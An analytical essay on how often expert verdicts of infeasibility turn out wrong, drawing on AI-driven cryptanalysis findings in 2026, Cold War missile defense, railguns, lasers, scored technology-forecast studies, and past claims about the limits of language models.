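Late failures like this have happened before and can be found without AI. Anthropic mentions SIKE, an earlier candidate that turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop.

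The work includes two small-scale examples of mistaken infeasibility judgments. When Anthropic had several copies of the model work together on HAWK, one copy rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. In a separate project on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, the model's first runs ended with the message that there was "nothing easy to find" in such a heavily studied cipher. After the researcher told it to look for new ideas anyway, it found a way to make the best attacks on a weakened AES 200 to 800 times faster. The weakened version has 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling, and even the improved attack is far from practical.

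The model's first answer was reasonable. Experts have attacked AES for 25 years without breaking the full cipher, while HAWK had been under review for two years. A long search that finds nothing is evidence of infeasibility, as it was for the hafnium bomb. But years of review are a poor measure of how thorough the search was if a model can do in 60 hours what reviewers had not done in two years.

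### The findings of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency nevertheless told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms.

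In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that each company had independently discovered flaws in certain algorithms that secure internet traffic, while its researchers were testing unreleased models. The flaws are mathematical, so they are as old as the algorithms themselves. The companies said that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They moved the deadline for converting their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

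Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had already confirmed to journalists on December 3 that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and he kept Britain's deadline for the most important systems at the end of 2030.

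The findings apparently do not break RSA-2048, according to a *Financial Times* report based on two unnamed people and relayed in bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). Bitcoin, which uses a different kind of signature, fell about 15 percent in a day, although no public evidence shows that the findings endanger it. Segal (2026), in *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, argues that many people misread the warnings as announcements that current encryption had failed.

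Some of the confusion came from another Anthropic result, published on November 30, which describes how a quantum computer might attack two of NIST's post-quantum standards. The attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). NIST (2026) assessed the research and remains confident in its standards.

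Outsiders cannot yet assess the December findings, because a weakness can mean many things. Cryptographers call a cipher broken if any attack is faster than trying every key, even one that would take longer than the age of the universe. A spy agency cares whether it can read the messages. The findings refute the belief that no such attack exists against the unnamed algorithms. As far as the public knows, nobody can use one to read real traffic, though the companies' new deadline suggests that they do not expect this to remain true for long.

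Some messages also have to stay secret for decades. An enemy can record them today and read them once someone finds a way to break the cipher, much as the Venona codebreakers read messages years after they were sent in 1944. Moving to a new cipher protects only the messages people send afterward.

A panel of cryptographers that reviewed the November papers recommended combining algorithms built on different mathematics, so that one discovery cannot break them all. The Eastport group made the same argument for independent battle groups, and it has the same weakness here if the algorithms share a flaw that nobody has noticed. The other common advice is to build systems so that engineers can replace a cipher quickly. *Cryptographic agility* (2026), from Britain's NCSC, recommends this because cryptography is developing "more quickly than we are used to".

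## Promises of success that failed, and what insiders and critics can know

Experts have also made the opposite mistake and promised weapons that failed. Herbert Lin, a physicist by training who works at Stanford, collects American examples in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, including early missile defenses, laser weapons and the Navy's railgun. He had already taken a side in this argument in 1985, when he wrote that reliable software for missile defense might be impossible.

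### Nike Zeus and Nike-X

Nike Zeus was the Army's first defense against ICBMs. Ground radars guided a nuclear-armed interceptor to a point near the incoming warhead. A few weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, General Maxwell Taylor, the Army's chief of staff, told Congress that "we can have an antimissile defense" at an affordable price. The Missile Defense Agency's official history, *Nike Zeus* (2009), quotes the speech. In 1961 Richard Morse, the Army's director of research and development, testified that no competent technical person he knew questioned a "single facet" of the system.

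The president's science advisers doubted Zeus's technical feasibility at the time, although Lin writes that nobody did. The President's Science Advisory Committee's *Nike-Zeus* (1960), a secret memorandum written the year before Morse testified, concluded that nobody had shown that Zeus could defend the country against a massive attack. The committee expected that the Soviet Union could counter Zeus for less than the system cost, and saw no case "in the foreseeable future" for the 70 batteries that military commanders wanted. It still recommended spending $272 million on research and tests. It also thought a few batteries might be useful against an accidental launch or a weaker country, the same argument people make for a limited defense today.

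The Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), a draft memorandum from Defense Secretary Robert McNamara to President Johnson, gives the numbers behind these doubts. A typical battery would have had 50 interceptors, and the Army planned to fire three at each attacking missile, so one battery could engage 16 objects. If each missile released ten convincing decoys with its warhead, two missiles would exhaust the battery. Zeus was also too slow to wait for the air to separate the decoys from the warheads.

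From June 1962 to November 1963 the Army fired Zeus interceptors at real ICBMs over the Pacific. The Missile Defense Agency lists 13 tests, with nine successes, three partial successes and one failure. These results support Morse on the components, but the tests were easy. Time's *The Flyswatters* reported that in one early test the target released no decoys and carried a transmitter to help the interceptor find it. The Pentagon gave up on Zeus in January 1963, after four of the tests, and turned to a new design, Nike-X.

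Nike-X had electronically steered radars that could follow many objects at once, and a second, much faster interceptor, Sprint. In 1966 Stanley Resor, the Secretary of the Army, told Congress that "all major engineering problems have been solved". That September a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged rapid deployment feasible. It thought the system could stay effective against China and "possibly" the Soviet Union. The board's chairman was Frederick Seitz, who later dismissed the American Physical Society's study of beam weapons.

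Resor was mostly right about the engineering, since the interceptors and radars later went into service with Safeguard. In a draft memorandum that December, McNamara advised against deployment because he expected the Soviet Union to respond by building more missiles, which would leave the United States no safer even with better engineering.

### The railgun

A railgun fires a projectile with electricity instead of gunpowder. A very large current runs up one metal rail, across a sliding conductor behind the projectile, and back down the other rail. The magnetic field between the rails pushes the conductor forward with a force

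F = ½ L′ I²,

where I is the current and L′ is the inductance of the rails per meter, typically about half a millionth of a henry.

The US Navy wanted a railgun that could fire a 10 kg projectile at 2.5 km a second, which takes about 32 million joules. Over a ten-meter barrel, that requires an average force of 3.2 million newtons and a current of about 3.6 million amperes. The rails get hot from the current and from friction where the conductor slides along them, so the barrel wears out quickly. The gun also needs a lot of power. At ten shots a minute, the projectiles alone carry away more than 5 megawatts, and a gun that turns a third of its electricity into motion would draw 16 megawatts. Most American destroyers of the time generated less than 10 megawatts for the whole ship.

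The Navy canceled its railgun program in 2021 after spending about $500 million over fifteen years. Lin blames barrel wear, slow rate of fire and limited power on ships, along with cost and competition from hypersonic missiles and lasers. He calls the technical problems insurmountable, which goes too far, because Japan kept working on railguns and fired one from a ship in 2023.

The promises are hard to score. A program officer at the Office of Naval Research called the railgun a "revolutionary leap", and an executive at BAE Systems, which built a prototype, said it could "revolutionize naval warfare". Neither gave a deadline or a standard of performance, so no test result could refute their claims. Many of the quotations that Lin collects about lasers and hypersonic missiles have the same defect. Morse and Resor, by contrast, made claims that could be checked.

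### Lasers, from missiles to drones

The Airborne Laser was a megawatt-class chemical laser in a Boeing 747, meant to destroy ballistic missiles during their boost phase. Sheila Widnall, a former Secretary of the Air Force, said it was "possible" that the laser belonged with the atomic bomb, the jet engine and the microchip. It destroyed a missile in flight during a test off California in February 2010, but the Pentagon mothballed it in December 2011.

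Defense Secretary Robert Gates objected that the Air Force would have to use it from a fleet of 747s "circling slowly inside enemy air space", waiting for someone to launch a missile. He had told Congress in 2009 that firing from a safe distance would take a laser 20 to 30 times as powerful. A beam's intensity falls with the square of the distance, so a laser that powerful could fire from about five times as far away.

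Lin, whose article appeared in the spring of 2026, also says that no nation had yet documented a battlefield kill with a laser, but this was already out of date. On May 28, 2025, the Israel Ministry of Defense announced in *Israel MOD, Israeli Air Force, and Rafael Reveal* (2025) that prototype lasers had intercepted "scores of enemy threats" during the war that began in October 2023. Janes reported that the ministry also released a video of what it said were drones being destroyed. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use as laser system* puts the total at about 40 Hezbollah drones in the fall of 2024. Lin could object that Israel was judging its own weapon, but he does not mention the announcement.

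Other countries have since reported kills of their own:

- In August 2026 the US Army shot down three drug-cartel drones near the Mexican border, as Stone (2026), in *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border*, reported. In February the military had shot down a US government drone with a laser by mistake.
- On November 25 an adviser to Ukraine's president said that a Ukrainian laser had destroyed a jet-powered Russian drone. Cook (2026), in *Laser shoots down Russian drone in world first, says Ukraine*, gives the laser's range as up to one kilometer. So far the claim rests on that adviser's word, as INSS's *A Breakthrough for Air Defense?* (2026) points out.

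The US Army also signed a $464.8 million contract for laser weapons, according to Stanciuc (2026, *US Army buys laser weapons in a $464.8m contract*). By November, a laser weapon was guarding President Trump's Florida estate (Trevithick, 2026, *Laser Weapon Now Guarding Trump’s Mar-a-Lago Estate*).

These lasers do a much easier job than the Airborne Laser. With the same power and mirror, a beam can be 10,000 times as intense at one kilometer as at 100, and a small drone is slow and flimsy. The successes therefore refute Lin's statement about battlefield kills, but they do not fulfill the promise to shoot down ballistic missiles. The Jerusalem Post's sources expect that capability to take another five to ten years or longer.

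Even the easier job of shooting down drones, rockets and mortar shells at short range has run late. Israel's most powerful laser, Iron Beam, should hit them up to about 10 km away for a few shekels a shot. On December 28, the defense ministry announced its delivery in *Israel MOD and Rafael Deliver First Operational High-Power Laser System* (2025). The chairman of Rafael, its manufacturer, said early in 2026 that the remaining preparations would take several days. In August the army still had only one system and could not use it in combat, according to *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but ‘game-changing’ laser shield remains offline* (Zomer, 2026). The air force explained the laser's small role in the 2026 war with Iran differently, saying it needed 14 batteries to make a real difference.

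### The fallacy of the last move

Many failed promises were made without considering how the opponent would respond. In a 1969 article, Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory and later an arms negotiator, called this the fallacy of the last move. People who commit it expect a new weapon to give a lasting advantage.

Lin's main example is the missile with several warheads. After its engines stop, a small maneuvering stage releases the warheads one at a time, changing course between releases so that each flies to a different target. The United States introduced these missiles in 1970, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defenses. In 1971 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird called them the last frontier of American advantage in strategic nuclear weapons. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was deploying its own, on bigger missiles that could carry more warheads.

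This left both countries worse off. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and a warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target silo. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 1,000 destroys 800 missiles and has none left, while the victim still has 200. If every missile carries eight, the attacker can aim two warheads at each silo using only 250 missiles. That destroys 96 percent of the victim's force (1 − 0.2²) and leaves the attacker with 750 missiles against 40. Each side then has a strong reason to fire first in a crisis.

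Lin says American officials assumed that nobody would match their miniaturized warheads for a generation, but McNamara's 1966 memorandum shows that some of them thought it could happen sooner. It estimated that the Soviet Union could have accurate multiple warheads by about 1971 or 1972 if it started at once, which was only a few years too early. The Pentagon therefore had a good forecast of the Soviet response five years before Laird's remark.

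Critics can commit the same fallacy. When they say that jamming has made guided weapons obsolete, or that a new radar has done the same to stealth, they assume that nobody will respond to the countermeasure. The fiber-optic drones used in Ukraine, for example, were a response to jamming.

### Why officials promise too much

Lin traces excessive optimism to psychology, military culture and the way the Pentagon distributes money. The psychological causes include the planning fallacy, which is the habit of estimating a project's cost and schedule from a best case instead of from what similar projects took. He illustrates it with a shield for the continental United States built in three years for $175 billion, which is close to what President Trump promised for Golden Dome. Another cause is motivated reasoning, which means accepting welcome conclusions on weaker evidence than unwelcome ones.

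The cultural causes include the belief, which Americans drew from radar and the atomic bomb, that technology wins wars, and a "can-do" spirit in which doubt is seen as a lack of commitment. The Army spent at least $19 billion on its Future Combat System, a network of vehicles, robots and sensors, before canceling it. Researchers at RAND found that its managers thought they had to stay positive to keep people motivated. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's Secretary of Defense, wrote that missile defense was "so eminently desirable that we can and will find solutions". Clarke had made much the same claim in *Profiles of the Future*.

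Officials have a budgetary reason to sound confident even if they are not, because a manager who describes a program's problems candidly may lose its funding to a rival. Lin concedes that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a manager who sounds confident is misleading them or has convinced himself. Nike Zeus fits the budgetary explanation well. According to the Missile Defense Agency, the Army was losing budget fights in the 1950s because it had no long-range nuclear mission, and Taylor was trying to win it a larger share of the budget. Supporters of Zeus also ran full-page magazine advertisements listing the towns that would profit from the contracts.

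But rivalry also produces pessimism. The Air Force had its own missile-defense project, Wizard, and was among the loudest critics of Zeus. Lin's causes are all plausible, but he does not measure how much each contributed, and he says little about the interests that lead people to call a rival's weapon infeasible.

He also endorses the futurist Roy Amara's law that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Early forecasters concentrate on the obvious uses. Kathleen Hicks, a former deputy secretary of defense, cites electricity, which armies have hardly ever used to electrocute enemy soldiers but use to run their radios, radars and computers. Lin's example is GPS, which was clumsy in 1991 and is now in nearly every American weapon.

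Like Clarke's law, Amara's law gives no dates, so people can always say that a failed promise belongs to the short run. It also describes the technologies that survived. Nobody writes about the long-run importance of a weapon that armies gave up, and Lin admits that such innovations stop attracting attention.

### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, whose history of missile guidance covers the dispute between Draper and Gamow, noticed that doubts about missile accuracy varied with people's distance from the work. Many of the engineers who produced the accuracy figures were uncertain about them, knowing how many assumptions went into them. The officers and managers who used the figures had few doubts. Doubt rose again among people hostile to the missile program or committed to a rival weapon such as the bomber. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because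 a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work dips in the middle. He sketched the curve from his interviews and did not measure it.

Zeus fits the sketch. In a study finished in 1956, Bell Laboratories, which designed the system, had identified the problem of telling warheads from decoys. Taylor and Morse, who promoted the system but did not design it, sounded certain. The Air Force and many outside scientists were doubtful.

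Other cases don't fit the trough well. Draper was as close to inertial guidance as anyone and never seems to have doubted it. Denys Overholser was equally confident about the stealth aircraft whose shape he had calculated, and both men were right. The trough also leaves out a common kind of outsider, who doubts the official figures but is certain that the weapon will fail.

The trough describes who doubts, which is a poor guide to who is right. The Air Force had a selfish reason to criticize Zeus, but its criticism was sound. The adviser who accused Lockheed of faking its stealth data had ties to a competing technology, and he was wrong.

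### When secret information helps

President Kennedy spent hundreds of hours studying Zeus and could not understand why scientists disagreed so sharply about a technical question. They disagreed partly because some were judging the components and others were judging the whole system under attack.

Insiders have a large advantage in judging claims about components because they have the test data, while outsiders have to work from whatever becomes public. Television footage was enough for Postol to expose the Army's claims for the Patriot, but it badly misled him about Iron Dome. The insiders' advantage was even clearer with stealth, since hardly anyone outside the program could have known how small the radar echo of Lockheed's model was until it had been tested on the range.

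Secret data help much less with the claim that a system will work against a determined enemy, because nobody has data from a battle that has not happened. The science advisers' secret argument against Zeus closely resembles the one that Bethe and Garwin published against Sentinel in 1968. Bethe and Garwin also knew many secrets, but readers could follow their argument without knowing any. Both judgments have held up for more than half a century.

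Secrecy did harm the public debate. Morse could tell Congress that no competent person he knew had doubts, while the committee's memorandum was classified. Even an official with full access may not say in public what he advises in private. In December 1966 McNamara recommended against deploying a missile defense for any purpose, including defense against China. Nine months later he announced a defense against China. His 1966 draft said only that deployment was premature, so he may have changed his mind about the timing, but he was also under heavy pressure from Congress and the military.

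The most useful judges of Zeus were the science advisers, who had read the secret reports but whose careers didn't depend on the Army winning its contract. Lin recommends the same arrangement today, with independent technical reviews from the start of a program and fixed points at which the Pentagon decides whether to continue. Independent reviewers can still be wrong, as the Defense Science Board's optimism about Nike-X shows. A president can also remove them, as Nixon did when he abolished the science advisory committee in 1973, after some of its members had publicly opposed his plans for missile defense and a supersonic airliner.

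When no independent review exists, a statement that goes against the speaker's interests deserves extra weight. Garwin, a critic of missile defense, was more believable than a contractor would have been when he showed that the American Physical Society had underrated interceptors. For the same reason, the Israeli defense official's admission that Iron Beam was not working is better evidence than the chairman's expectation that it would be ready in days.

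### Why Lin's cases give no failure rate

Lin's cases show that officials with every technical advantage can be confidently wrong, and they suggest some reasons, but they don't show how often this happens. He picked technologies that people had called revolutionary, mostly ones that still matter today, and most of them had disappointed. Five failures out of ten promises would be much more alarming than five out of two hundred, and he does not count the promises. Clarke's collection of mistaken pessimists also doesn't show how often pessimists were wrong.

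The failures are also less final than they look. Lin writes that SDI led to no deployed defensive weapons, but the PAC-3 interceptor that now protects Ukraine and the Gulf states was developed from a missile that the SDI office funded in the 1980s. Lasers had shot down dozens of drones before his article appeared. To calculate a failure rate, someone would have to collect all the promises made in a given period and decide what would count as success, and by what date, before knowing how they turned out.

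## How often forecasts of military technology come true

A few researchers have scored whole sets of technology forecasts instead of picking out memorable ones. The success rates they found range from 14 percent to nearly 90 percent, largely because each team used a different test. These studies cover many predictions that a weapon will exist but very few that one won't, because forecasters seldom write down negative predictions.

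### 81 forecasts for 2020

In the 1990s several American authors described how armies would fight in 2020. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), by two leaders of the US Army Research Laboratory, takes 81 statements about ground warfare from five of these descriptions: a magazine article, a think-tank report, an Army planning project, a book by Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution and a novel by an Army intelligence officer.

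Ten senior Army scientists rated how fully each statement had come true, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely). A technology counted as achieved if someone in any country had finished and tested a working system, offered one for sale, or put one into use, even experimentally. When the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti generally took the prevailing opinion and gave extra weight to the judges who knew the field best.

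The average score was 0.76. The success rate was 81 percent if success means a score of at least 0.5, and 89 percent if it means pointing to a promising line of research. The second definition is too generous, since it gives credit for weapons that nobody has built. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), written for the NATO Defense College, Kott and Perconti restated the result as 76 percent or better, depending on the definition.

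Forecasts about information technologies did much better than forecasts about physical ones. The 38 statements on sensors, command systems, and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while the 43 on weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Chance alone would produce a gap this large 0.4 to 3.5 percent of the time, depending on how one counts half-true statements. Sensing scored highest, at 0.95, and weapons for targets in direct view scored lowest, at 0.50.

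Contradictions in the list account for at most 5 points of the 22-point gap between physical and information technologies. One statement puts an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship, while another says that no ground or air platform will have one. Two statements about lasers conflict in the same way, so at least two of the nine statements about direct-view weapons had to be false.

Many of the predictions were also easy to get right. One was that armies would use computers widely on the battlefield. Another was that drones would serve as scouts, which Israeli drones had already done over Lebanon in 1982. Nobody knows how well an ordinary officer of the 1990s would have done on the same list, so it is hard to say how much skill a score of 76 percent shows.

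Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, sets these results against famous blunders such as Vannevar Bush's verdict on intercontinental missiles. But the study can hardly test verdicts like Bush's, because only five of its 81 statements are negative. All five come from O'Hanlon's book, and the paper's list of statements gives no scores. By the study's own standard, they seem to have fared like this:

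- **No laser weapons on ground or air platforms.** This was wrong, because the US Army had mounted small lasers on ground vehicles by 2018.
- **No electromagnetic guns on ground or air platforms.** This was right.
- **No networks able to distribute imagery on the battlefield.** This was wrong, because American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan watched live drone video on portable screens.
- **Tanks no lighter than in the 1990s.** This was right for the main American tank, which got heavier.
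- **No battery-driven battlefield vehicles.** The answer depends on whether a small bomb-disposal robot counts as a vehicle.

Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats, so O'Hanlon may have been more careful than these lines suggest. Five verdicts from one author are also too few to estimate an error rate.

### Forecasts for 2000 and stricter tests

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts rated each innovation on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?" (as in "What were they thinking?").

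The experts judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. Albright found that about 80 percent of forecasts about computers and communication were correct, but no more than 50 percent were in any other field, including defense. The four worst forecasts included "inexpensive and reasonably effective" ground-based missile defense, human hibernation, and mining with nuclear explosives.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, estimates that about 45 percent of the forecasts came true overall and argues that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. They also listed "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at odds of up to five to one in favor, or a probability of 83 percent. They must therefore have considered the 100 main forecasts even more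 likely. Muehlhauser concedes that many of the main forecasts were ambiguous and that nobody asked other experts about the same list at the time.

Albright attributes the success of the computing forecasts to steady trends. Computers had been getting cheaper and more capable for years, so forecasters could extend the trend. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap between information and physical technologies in forecasts made a generation later, which makes it less likely that the gap is an accident of Kahn and Wiener's list. A pessimist who denied every forecast on Kott and Perconti's list would have been right about a third of the time on physical technologies, but only about one time in eight on information technologies.

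The success rate falls much further if the date has to be right. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) allowed the date to be off by up to 30 percent of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. Kott and Perconti report that 38 to 39 percent of forecasts for up to ten years ahead passed this test, but only 14 percent of those for 11 years or more.

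The figures of 76 and 14 percent don't contradict each other, because the studies define success differently. If an author in 1996 expected a weapon by 2020 and it appeared in 2003, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because the weapon arrived before their margin of 2013 to 2027.

Fye and colleagues tested nine features of a forecast and found that only its method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, which calculate from data instead of relying on opinion, were best at predicting when an event would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would. The forecasts were as likely to overestimate the time required as to underestimate it, which does not support the idea that experts always expect progress to be too slow.

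A review of the Army's STAR21 study found that its forecasts were too optimistic more often than too pessimistic. For *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21*, Lyons, Chait and Willcox (2008) asked Army scientists to grade the study's 1992 forecasts on 104 topics, most of which looked about 15 years ahead. The scientists gave the study a C. They judged roughly equal numbers of forecasts to be about right, too optimistic and wrong, and found that the study had missed about as many developments entirely, most notably the World Wide Web. Very few of the forecasts had underestimated progress.

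### When a panel answers "never"

In 1963 and 1964 RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, asked 82 experts, including Arthur C. Clarke, for forecasts about the next 50 years. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and can then change their own. Each of six panels went through four rounds.

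The weapons panel proposed 58 weapon systems but dropped 26 because a majority thought they were very unlikely to be developed in the foreseeable future, would not be effective enough, or both. This is one of the largest sets of negative judgments about weapons that any study has collected, but the chart of results shows only the 32 weapons the panel kept. The report's summary also doesn't separate the weapons the panel thought infeasible from those it thought not effective enough. Because of secrecy, members who knew about classified work could not use that knowledge, and the others had to guess.

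Of the weapons the panel kept, the last two were mind reading and mass hypnosis to recruit soldiers from the enemy's population. No army has either. A separate panel on space gave a median date of "never" for a military force on the Moon and for a fleet of strategic weapons orbiting the Sun.

No country has proven either judgment wrong, but none has seriously tried. A 1967 treaty bans military bases on the Moon and nuclear weapons in space, so governments had a legal reason as well as a technical one not to try.

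The panels' forecasts about missile defense were less accurate. Gordon and Helmer's summary for 1984 describes ground-launched interceptors as "quite effective" against ICBMs. The United States had closed Safeguard by then and made its first direct hit on a mock warhead only that year. The summary for 2000 adds effective defenses using air-launched missiles and energy beams, which nobody has built yet. Bauman's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020), a RAND article looking back at the study, gives examples of hits and misses but does not count them.

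O'Hanlon did count his. In 2000 he had argued against the popular idea that a revolution in warfare was coming. He predicted moderate, high or revolutionary progress by 2020 in each of 29 technologies. Moderate meant an improvement of at most a couple of tens of percent, high meant roughly 50 to 100 percent, and revolutionary meant that forces could do things they could not even attempt before. O'Hanlon (2018), in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, compared these predictions with what he thought had happened:

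| Predicted in 2000 | Turned out moderate | Turned out high | Turned out revolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (19) | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| High (8) | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Revolutionary (2) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

O'Hanlon gave himself an A-minus. He was right about 19 of the 29 technologies, or 66 percent. A forecaster who rated every technology "moderate" would have been right about 24, or 83 percent, but would have missed all three revolutions, in computer hardware, software and robotics. A pessimist can therefore have a high success rate and still be wrong about the changes that matter most. O'Hanlon also admits that he did not foresee that computers would make modern weapons so vulnerable to hacking.

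One of O'Hanlon's negative judgments rested on physics. Some enthusiasts had claimed that new sensors would make the oceans transparent, so that submarines could no longer hide. O'Hanlon replied that light and radio waves penetrate at most 100 to 200 meters of water and that sonar was already a mature technology. In 2018 submarines were still hard to find.

His judgment of rockets, which rested on an economic trend, has proved less accurate. He had predicted moderate progress and stood by that forecast in 2018 because the cost of reaching orbit had stayed roughly the same since the Apollo program. But he warned that reusable rockets might soon change that, and launch prices have since fallen sharply.

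### How a 10 percent error rate can look like 100 percent

None of these studies measures how often experts are wrong when they call a weapon infeasible. The collections of famous mistakes that people usually turn to for an answer, such as the one behind Clarke's first law, can't show this either.

Suppose experts made 100 infeasibility judgments and 10 of them later proved wrong. The numbers in this table are invented:

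| | All 100 verdicts | Only the famous errors | 90% of the errors and 10% of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Not refuted | 90 | 0 | 9 |
| Apparent error rate | 10% | 100% | 50% |

A book of famous errors contains only the 10 refuted verdicts, so its readers see experts fail every time. The book would be the same whether the experts had made 20 verdicts or 10,000. Even an author who includes some correct verdicts to be fair can end up with an error rate five times too high, because errors are much easier to find.

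Mistaken verdicts of infeasibility are easier to find than correct ones because a specific event refutes them. Once the Wright brothers flew, anyone could look up what Newcomb had written. No such event marks a correct verdict. The proposal is usually forgotten along with the verdict, as most of the death rays offered to the Air Ministry were, and nobody publishes a collection of the officials' refusals. Some correct verdicts also stay secret for years, like the science advisers' memorandum on Nike Zeus. And if a verdict has no deadline, there is no particular date on which it can be declared correct.

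### When a verdict stops the work that would test it

The opposite bias makes experts look more accurate than they are. A government that believes a weapon is infeasible may stop funding it, and if nobody builds it, the judgment appears to have been right. Gordon and Helmer listed self-fulfilling prophecies among the possible objections to their own method.

This could hide many errors. Suppose 30 of the 100 weapons in the example would have worked with enough funding, but the experts' verdicts persuaded governments to abandon 20 of those 30. Only 10 verdicts would then be refuted. A historian with a complete record of all 100 would calculate an error rate of 10 percent, although 30 percent of the verdicts were wrong.

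Bush's doubts about long-range missiles might never have been refuted if every government had permanently abandoned them. A verdict of infeasibility is better evidence if rivals ignore it and keep trying, or if experimenters test the idea before funding ends, as they did with the hafnium bomb. A verdict can also prompt the work that refutes it, as when Szilard began thinking about chain reactions after reading that Rutherford had dismissed atomic power.

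Positive forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. O'Hanlon writes that current research at weapons laboratories often shows what weapons will exist in two decades, because major weapons take about that long to develop. When Army planners predict an Army weapon, they are partly predicting what the Army will fund. Some of the accuracy that Kott and Perconti measured may therefore come from governments continuing to fund programs they have already started, although they do cancel some.

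### What a fair dataset would record

A fair test would need a list of verdicts that nobody had chosen for their outcomes. For each one, it would record:

1. Where the verdict came from. The researchers would pick a source in advance, such as all the reports of one advisory committee over twenty years, and include every infeasibility judgment in it.
2. The expert's exact words, along with the job, standard, deadline, resources and opponent they had in mind.
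3. A probability. If an expert is 90 percent sure of each verdict, about one in ten should turn out wrong, and that would not be a failure.
4. The ground for the verdict, what data the expert had seen and whether they had an interest in the answer.
5. How much money and time people in any country later spent trying to build the weapon. This would help to separate verdicts that survived serious attempts from those that nobody tested.
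6. The outcome on a fixed date. The judges should not know who made the verdict, and they should be able to mark it as sidestepped.

The list should also include positive forecasts about similar technologies, to show whether forecasters simply said no to everything. Kott and Perconti describe a rare study with this balance, though it concerned mental health care. In 1981 a panel predicted that nine of 18 possible developments would happen and the other nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved correct. Random guessing would do that well only about 5 percent of the time.

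The dataset would have to be large. With 10 errors in 100 verdicts, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 18 percent. Dividing those verdicts among six grounds would leave about 17 for each, too few to compare the error rates of, for instance, verdicts based on a law of nature and verdicts based on cost.

A RAND archive preserves the questions from a now-closed forecasting platform where 3,433 people gave probabilities on geopolitics, technology and policy. The platform published 409 questions, scored 298 and collected more than 180,000 written explanations.

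The main difficulty in evaluating long-range forecasts is waiting to see whether they come true. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder that published Muehlhauser's evaluation, considers new experiments the ideal method, but they would take at least ten years to produce results. Historians could avoid that wait by using old committee records, provided they choose the records before checking which weapons worked.

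## Claims about what AI cannot do

Anyone can test a claim about what AI cannot do as soon as a company releases a better model, whereas a judgment about a weapon can take decades to check. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, said that a system that learned only from text would never understand that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. He argued that even a "GPT-5000" would not know this, because nobody writes such things down. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, could answer questions of this kind.

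LeCun was talking about language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Most claims about what these models cannot do extrapolate from the models of the day, just as Pickering extrapolated from the technology of his day when he estimated how fast an airplane could go. A few rest on a theorem, cost or what an opponent will do.

### Planning and reasoning

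In 2023 Nouha Dziri and colleagues reported in *Faith and Fate* that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59 percent of the time. They argued that such models would fail at longer problems because errors build up, and LeCun made a similar argument that year. The arithmetic is the same as for Spinney's 100-part missile. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has a 0.004 percent chance of getting 1,000 steps right. But the argument assumes that nobody catches the mistakes and that the models never improve.

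*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argued that language models cannot plan by themselves, where planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Only about 12 percent of GPT-4's plans worked. On one set of 600 block-stacking problems, it solved 210, but when the researchers disguised the names of the blocks and actions, it solved one. Changing the names makes no difference to an ordinary planning program, so the researchers concluded that the model was probably recalling plans it had seen.

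They also gave a more basic reason, which is that a language model does the same amount of computing for each token, however hard the question, and so "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Like Rutherford's calculation about protons, this argument applies to one mechanism, in this case a model that has to answer at once. Later in 2024, companies began to sell reasoning models, which write out thousands of tokens of working before they answer and so can compute for longer on harder problems.

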